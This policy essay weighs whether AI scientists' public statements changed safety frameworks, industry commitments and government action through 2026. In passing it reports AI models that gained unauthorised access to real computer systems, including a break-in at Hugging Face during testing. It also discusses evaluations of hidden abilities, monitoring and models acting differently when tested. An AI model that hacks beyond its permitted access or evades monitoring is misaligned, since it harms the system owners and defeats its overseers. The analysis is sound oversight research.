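Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, less than four months after Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew more powerful, and to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. In its announcement, Anthropic credited the approach to ARC Evals, a small non-profit that tested AI models and is now called METR, though the timing is also consistent with the statement having had an effect.

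Anthropic's policy borrows most clearly from biology. The company sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", which it said it had modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. The biosafety levels descend in part from the NIH's P1 to P4 laboratories. On this evidence, the 1975 conference influenced the company's rules more visibly than the AI conference held at the same centre in 2017.

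OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023. When OpenAI announced the team responsible for the framework, it cited the commitments it had made at the White House that July. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and acknowledged the wider discussion of such policies among developers and evaluators.

Some people were involved in both the statements and the frameworks. Paul Christiano, who won one of the smallest of the 2015 safety grants, later founded the research centre that ARC Evals grew out of. Amodei attended the 2017 conference, signed the 2023 statement and runs the company that wrote the first framework. They could easily have brought ideas from the statements into the frameworks. But Amodei had already co-written a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, so his existing concern about AI might explain both his signature and his company's framework, without either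 causing the other.

OpenAI's 2018 charter is the company policy that the 2017 principles are most likely to have influenced. In it, OpenAI worried about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing and help if a careful rival came close to building AGI first. Three of OpenAI's leaders had been at Asilomar fifteen months earlier, when participants agreed that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners. The charter is more specific than that principle because it commits OpenAI to a particular action. However, OpenAI did not cite the principles, and its founders had already promised in 2015 to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of the organisation's own interests.

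### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. One danger they promised to look for was that a model could "self-replicate", a word that also appears in the 2017 principles, but they had a more recent source for it because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for this ability before its release in March 2023. Company heads had also met officials at the White House in early May 2023, before the extinction statement.

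*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of these promises. It scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. The team searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

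The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple scored 13.3%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (The abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and the results section as 22.9%. The higher figure cannot be right, because no company got full marks, so with eleven zeros the average could not exceed about 21%.)

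A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight was about reporting to the public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them did not make models that produce either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

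The larger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven original signers averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments. The gap would then reflect which companies signed first rather than any effect of signing. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge what the companies would have done without it.

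At least one recorded practice must have been new. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The government founded the institute after the first companies signed, so neither company could already have been doing this. But the institute's creation may explain the change just as well as the promise does.

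### Seoul, and the retreat from pausing

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This time they accepted a deadline, with each agreeing to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

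Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. I think this is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what developers did, at least on paper, because four competitors produced the same unusual kind of document in the same month when no law yet required it.

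Other signers missed the deadline by more than a year. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, reviewers were still asking the French developer Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, to publish a full framework. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. The table compares some of their grades with the scores for the White House commitments.

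| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | B− | D+ |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C | D |
| Meta | 66.7% | C− | F |

Anthropic scored highest overall, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers thought companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

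They also found that all four companies in the table had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is an understandable response to the collective action problem, but it lets each company wait for the others. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

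This retreat counts against the idea that the statements steadily improved developers' conduct. A pledge to pause is the part of a framework closest to the 1974 moratorium and to what the 2023 pause letter called for. Companies weakened that pledge while calls for restraint were growing. They may not even have broken the commitments they made in Seoul, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

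The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the index is not a neutral audit. The panel also included David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement, and Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who have signed several of the other statements. The panel's grade for "existential safety" is an opinion about how well companies have prepared for a danger that some experts doubt. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on opinion, because anyone can compare a company's old framework with its new one.

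### What METR found at Anthropic

Grades based on public documents cannot show what happens inside a company. Anthropic has gone further than most in allowing outside scrutiny. It publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews the reports.

The August 2026 report covered, among other things, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims, including that the models were probably not hiding strong abilities and that monitoring would probably stop much of the harm they might attempt. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and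 they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to how it had trained the models. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

By this account, Anthropic's good record so far is little evidence of good conduct. A careless laboratory working with a weak bacterium would also have a good record, but the bacterium's weakness would protect it only until it switched to a stronger one.

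METR wrote this review from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced better terms. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space, and gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Amodei had promised this kind of access in his September essay on slowing AI, so in this case a public statement led to a change in conduct within about five weeks, though the change was easier to arrange than most because Amodei runs the company.

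The new access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, but readers have to trust its judgement of what was removed.

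### Testing two of the 2017 principles

Two of the Asilomar AI Principles, on race avoidance and recursive self-improvement, apply directly to what the leading developers are now doing. A research leader at OpenAI signed the Principles.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would presumably help design its successors, which is the case the self-improvement principle was written for. The principle calls for strict control measures rather than a ban, so OpenAI complies if it has such measures.

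In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI tracks self-improvement as one of three dangers. A model reaches the "critical" level if, for example, it can do research better than the best human scientists, or if it lets OpenAI make a whole generation's progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it could reach its research goal and be required by its own rules to stop. These rules are far more precise than anything in the 2017 Asilomar principles.

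But OpenAI wrote the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and can change it. The same framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Loosening safeguards because a competitor lacks them is hard to reconcile with the race avoidance principle, though OpenAI could reply that it has to announce any such change publicly.

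Anthropic has a similar problem. In February 2026 it argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and its reviewers cannot agree on whether a model has passed a written threshold, nobody could settle whether its measures are "strict".

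The companies can reasonably argue that they have followed the race-avoidance principle. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and its six members had the six highest scores for the White House commitments. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results. Few industries have rivals that do this, and it is surely a form of the cooperation the principle calls for.

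Evidence from inside OpenAI points the other way. In summer 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times later obtained company emails about the months before. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the emails showed executives had called for faster model testing, the testing had gone ahead without adequate security checks, and the company had ignored staff who raised concerns. This is close to what most people would mean by cutting corners. But the principle refers to corner-cutting "on safety standards", and no common standard existed for how securely to isolate a model during tests. A company could therefore cooperate with its rivals through an industry body, rush its own testing, and still claim with some justification that it never broke the principle.

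### Do codes of ethics change engineers' decisions?

In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether loosely worded principles can still do some good when engineers keep them in mind. They used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations involving matters such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. They found no difference between the answers of participants who had first read the code and the answers of those who had not.

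The result is discouraging, but the experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. Its participants also read somebody else's code of ethics once, whereas the AI researchers at Asilomar argued about their own principles for days. A much larger study published the same year was also discouraging, though it was not directly about engineers. Verschuere and colleagues repeated a famous experiment in which people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle. They tested more than 4,000 participants at 19 laboratories and did not find the effect.

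Neither experiment provides much evidence about safety frameworks, because a written rule like the one that slowed Astra doesn't depend on an engineer remembering to act ethically. The experiments are more relevant to the 2017 principles, most of which have no such rule attached.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments on the first day, did not sign.

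The companies agreed to four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The steps had no dates at first. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force in early December.

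| Step | What each company promised | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems | A plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Team formed by 31 December |
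| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Auditor hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the teams and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The steps go beyond the 2023 commitments in one important way, by giving named groups of people the job of checking. The signers of the 2023 pause letter wanted shared safety protocols, but under the accord each company writes its own. The auditor then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. In the 1970s, by contrast, a university biosafety committee checked laboratories against rules that the NIH had written.

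No government body is responsible for enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration announced no penalty for companies that ignore it. He also talked about a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of audit, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair when the company chooses and pays its inspector.

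The accord may not have required much new work either. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. Anthropic, for instance, already worked with METR, an outside evaluator. The accord probably requires more new work from Nvidia, which scored 50% on the White House commitments, and from xAI, which got an F in the July index. If xAI has a working safety team and an outside auditor by the new year, that will be better evidence that the accord had an effect than anything Anthropic does.

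An earlier agreement is even harder to assess. In August 2026 the leading developers and the government settled on another voluntary framework, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that its text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company is following it.

### What else could have improved conduct?

The accord followed appeals from scientists, employees and executives, but it also followed the industry's worst run of safety failures until then. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to those failures. The accord's wording supports this. The companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes what had just happened and does not resemble any of the earlier statements.

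The incidents also changed practice directly. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed changes the company had made in the month since it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company blamed the incidents on poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Because it attributed the changes to its own incidents and made them within weeks, there is little reason to credit an open letter.

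Lawsuits give companies another reason to be careful. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in and that eight state attorneys general sued it in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The second warning would have been strange in a prospectus before 2023. The extinction statement may have helped make such wording respectable, but companies also list risks in a prospectus so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding those risks.

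Pressure from customers and the public is harder to measure. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Business customers can use the safety index to question their suppliers, but I know of no developer that changed its practices because a customer left over safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Companies that want to avoid stricter laws have a reason to look responsible now.

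Laws already in force are the strongest rival explanation for the improvement in safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or expanded frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so it is no longer possible to say how much of this work they would have done voluntarily. The frameworks of February 2025 are better evidence for the effect of voluntary promises because neither set of duties applied yet.

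The California law may also help explain why companies weakened their pledges to pause. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The penalty makes the remaining promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to remove any promise they might not want to keep.

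## Did the statements change what governments do?

Governments now put some of the strongest pressure on AI developers, so the scientists' statements may have worked indirectly, by persuading officials to act. An NIH committee adopted the biologists' provisional rules the day after the vote at Asilomar, and the NIH issued binding guidelines sixteen months later. No government has adopted an AI statement in this way. Officials have quoted the statements, endorsed one and set up institutions that the statements probably influenced, but the rules that developers must obey have mostly come from other sources.

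### California's resolutions

The clearest case of a government adopting a scientists' text is also one of the least important. In 2018 both houses of the California Legislature passed ACR 215, a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar AI Principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 conference, added the legislature to its list of endorsers in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

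A resolution of this kind records an opinion and creates no duties. A legislator introduced a nearly identical one, ACR 96, in June 2023, and its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send out copies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *ACR 96* (2023), lists no registered support or opposition. Companies lobby hard over rules that would cost them money, so they presumably expected this resolution to cost them nothing.

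The extinction statement had appeared thirteen days before the second resolution, and the committee's analyst quoted it in full. But she conceded that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat". The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 that August. The legislative history in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) ends nine days later with a referral to a Senate committee, so the second endorsement seems to have lapsed. (One database labels its copy of the California Legislature's text "enacted", with a date in November 2024, which is probably a mistake.)

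The same analysis lists four other AI bills from that year that would have done more. Legislators had held back a bill to create a state AI office and another to regulate automated decision tools. The sponsor had postponed a third, for a working group on AI. Only a bill to list the state's own high-risk systems was still advancing. Legislators evidently found it much easier to agree on values than on what to do or pay for. California adopted the principles, but they contained so little to enforce that they could hardly have changed conduct. The state's later law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, a requirement that was not among the 23 principles.

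### Europe and the two statements of 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (von der Leyen, *2023 State of the Union Address*, 2023). A few days earlier, at the G20 summit, she had found it telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023).

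The policies in her speech are harder to credit to the statement. The main one was the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, two years before the statement. Von der Leyen used the warning to urge lawmakers to finish it quickly. She also wanted a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. Canada and France had already announced such a panel in 2018.

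The pause letter of March 2023 is more likely than the extinction statement to have influenced the AI Act. In April, leading members of the European Parliament who were working on the bill answered with an open letter. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming passages but shared its central concern, and they promised rules for the most powerful models. Parliament's committees approved such rules in May, before the extinction statement was published, and the final law puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

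The pause letter probably came closer than any other AI open letter to changing a binding rule. But the EU's member states had already added general-purpose AI to their own draft of the AI Act in December 2022, so the letter may only have strengthened an addition that was coming anyway. Lawmakers also did not adopt the letter's main request, a moratorium.

### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

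Britain reacted faster. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech that October, shortly before the summit. The timing and the quotation suggest that the statement had some influence, but it probably helped him defend a plan that was already forming. His government had announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models in April, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement appeared.

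The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States both signed, as *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes. The governments had adopted the scientists' concern, but none agreed to limit its own developers.

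Governments did take some action afterward, spending money and creating institutions. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent institute for testing AI models, now called the AI Security Institute. The countries at the summit also commissioned a review of the evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. An advisory panel had one member each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

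The panel gives "technical feedback only", according to an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. This makes it easier for rival governments to take part, since nominating an adviser does not commit them to anyone else's regulations. The drawback is that the report gives regulators no rule to adopt. An official can learn from it that some models behave differently when they are being tested, but must still decide what to require of developers.

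The United States backed the first full edition, in January 2025, but not the second. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The officials gave no public reason. They may have objected to something in the text, but the government had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before, so a general retreat from international bodies seems at least as likely. The panel had members from 30 countries in November 2025 and from 29 in 2026, which is consistent with one country leaving.

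The experts could finish their work without American support. But the review is meant to give all the main governments the same account of the evidence, and the United States, which oversees most of the leading developers, has now declined to endorse that account.

There are some signs that policymakers use the reports. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an off-the-record discussion among policy specialists in July 2026. Participants thought international bodies were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of Bengio's report and one from a new UN scientific panel. The panel has 40 members and Bengio co-chairs it, so it is close to what von der Leyen proposed in 2023. Its chairs also refused to recommend policies, because they thought this would politicise its evidence.

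Governments, however, do not necessarily share the scientists' priorities. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers asked governments, companies, academics and others what mattered most. Most groups put safety first. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' ability to develop and use AI.

### What became of the Beijing red lines?

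The Beijing statement of March 2024 allows a closer test, because its wording is distinctive enough to look for in later documents. The table compares it with four of them. Two of these, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Paris Call, are from late 2026. The Paris Call appears in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

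| Text | Date | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | March 2024 | No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and ..." |
| Ministers' statement at the Seoul summit | May 2024 | Severe risks could come from systems that replicate "without explicit human approval or permission" |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | Future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power |
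| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | A new institution could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Developers will be able "to shut down model operations within their control" |

The Seoul statement's wording is very close to the Beijing statement's, and it came only ten weeks later. But the ministers wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term that ARC Evals had already used for the ability it looked for in GPT-4. China also did not sign the Seoul statement, although more than half of the Beijing signers were based there. Bengio signed in Beijing and chaired the interim scientific report prepared for Seoul. The most likely explanation is that a small circle of experts supplied similar language to both meetings, and that the Beijing statement was one of several ways this language reached the ministers.

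China's cybersecurity standards committee released its framework six months after the Beijing statement. The framework describes replication and power seeking as possible future risks. Both are on the scientists' list, and several signers were close enough to officials to pass it on. The framework also covers the risk that AI might become self-aware, which the Beijing signers had not mentioned, so the drafters must have had other sources too. They probably adopted the scientists' concerns, but they did not adopt the prohibitions, because the framework is guidance and does not forbid anyone to build AI with these abilities.

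The statements' influence is harder to trace in the two texts from 2026, neither of which contains the phrase "red line". The idea of convening states when a model crosses a threshold resembles the tripwires proposed in Venice, but companies had been writing thresholds into their own frameworks since 2023. The Paris wording on shutdown is narrower than the scientists' demand of October 2023, which covered every copy of a system. The Paris signers promised to stop only what is within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models.

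Testimony from officials would be the best evidence that the statements changed policy, but there is very little of it. Ya-Qin Zhang said that governments had drawn on the dialogues, but he is one of the conveners, not an official. No Chinese official seems to have publicly named the Beijing statement as the source of a rule. Supporters of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, governments had not reached one.

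### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have been discussing AI since 2023, mostly for ordinary diplomatic reasons. The two governments agreed at a summit that November to pursue talks, and they settled on a bilateral dialogue when the US secretary of state visited China the following April, according to Trivium China's *Talking about talking about AI safety* (2024). The meeting took place in May 2024. American officials quoted in The Decoder's *US and China to hold AI safety talks* said they wanted to reduce the risk of "miscalculation and unintended conflict" and to complain about Chinese uses of AI. They ruled out technical cooperation.

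These efforts achieved little. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed over unrelated disputes.

The most important result came outside that dialogue, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a specific promise about a catastrophic risk, though neither side can easily check that the other is keeping it. The AI scientists' statements probably contributed little, because the Beijing red lines cover AI that helps people design weapons of mass destruction, but not AI that decides when to launch them. The United States had also written human control into its own nuclear policy in 2022, so American diplomats were asking China to match an existing commitment.

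The official US-China AI dialogue stopped for two years after May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the Tsinghua researcher Xiao (2026) calls this gap "remarkable" given the pace of development. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work out how to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models" (quoted in Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

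The scientists at the London dialogue had warned about criminals and terrorists using AI only a month earlier, but Bessent was probably reacting to the same models they were rather than to their warning. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model that April because of its hacking ability, and Geopolitechs had asked in an earlier article whether Mythos was restarting the talks.

In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely except that the White House calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither version defines an incident. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during testing by its developer. The channel would be useful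 if officials in Washington knew about the break-in and thought it serious enough to report, but they have not said publicly what they would consider serious enough.

The channel resembles a 2024 proposal by the scientists in Venice that national authorities report incidents to one another. But governments have used hotlines to prevent accidental wars since the 1960s, and by September, real AI break-ins over the summer had given them another reason for concern.

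The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China stressed in its account that AI must stay under human control. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. However, Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

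The scientists can claim to have helped prepare for talks between governments. *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast, covers the American think tank's long-running Track II dialogue with Tsinghua. The organisers say they could explore new issues before the two governments had settled their positions, and they attribute the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Some of the same people take part in the scientists' dialogues. Fu Ying, one of the signers, was the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works. When officials meet, they therefore have colleagues who have already argued over the terms. It would be hard to show that the official meetings happened because of this.

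### Four proposals in ten weeks

Between late September and the end of November 2026, world leaders produced an unusual number of texts on controlling AI. None of the four in the table is binding.

| Proposal | Who made or signed it | What it would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Make testing before release mandatory, and explore an international institution | None |
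| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies, on the Dutch government's list | Create a common framework for evaluating models, with shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
| UN appeal, 23 November | The secretary-general, António Guterres | Create a global framework for managing risks, with independent oversight | One year |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain | Agree on human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

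The September call, led by Norway and Finland, gives scientists some credit. It says that "leading scientists and executives are warning" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, but the previous sentence mentions AI systems that had recently got into real computer systems without permission. Reports that 22 countries signed at the start, such as *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), seem to count names rather than countries. Two of the signers are Finnish, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. China, the United States, Britain and France were not on the original list. Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the call.

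Bengio also addressed governments directly on 23 September, when he briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council together with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Less than seven weeks later, the Paris signers said they saw value in classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about serious ones. There is a documented link, because the Paris text cites the Security Council meeting as groundwork. But Altman had made much the same request at that meeting, and he may well have had more influence as an executive subject to the rules.

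The Paris signers also listed the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting and the September call among their sources. Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by governments, and the other two sources came from governments. The list includes no statement by scientists. But Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, supported the Paris Call, and a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, lists it among the signers. Counts of the signers vary because the text stayed open for signature. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

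Some of the Paris commitments are qualified in ways that weaken them. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep that promise without changing anything. The signers also recognised the value of exploring whether an international mechanism for sharing warnings would help. The scientists' containment letter of October had gone much further, asking for compulsory reports to an international body. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked effective enforcement.

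The promise to install shutdown mechanisms is firmer because it covers models during training and internal use as well as after release. An inspector could check whether a company has such a mechanism, but no one is responsible for inspections.

### How the warnings reached Andy Burnham

Britain's proposal shows how scientists' influence may have changed since 2023. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this view to his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies, and does not mention an open letter.

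Burnham had the institute publish its briefing letter to him. Its experts wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Scientists at the Venice dialogue had given much the same warning from outside government two years earlier. The government now employs specialists who can give that warning directly to the prime minister.

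The institute grew out of the taskforce and the Bletchley summit, which the extinction statement may have helped along. If so, the statement still has a modest, indirect effect on British policy and spending three years later, alongside several other causes. The latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

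The compact is still a plan. The only legislation in Burnham's announcement was a cyber security bill, not yet passed, that would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, whether or not the attacker used AI.

### Where the binding rules are

The US government has mostly chosen voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most powerful models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues explain. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Even the voluntary White House accord was prompted more by that summer's incidents than by scientists.

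The US government restricted a frontier developer in 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. Officials used an existing power for national security reasons, and scientists had not called for its use in any of their statements.

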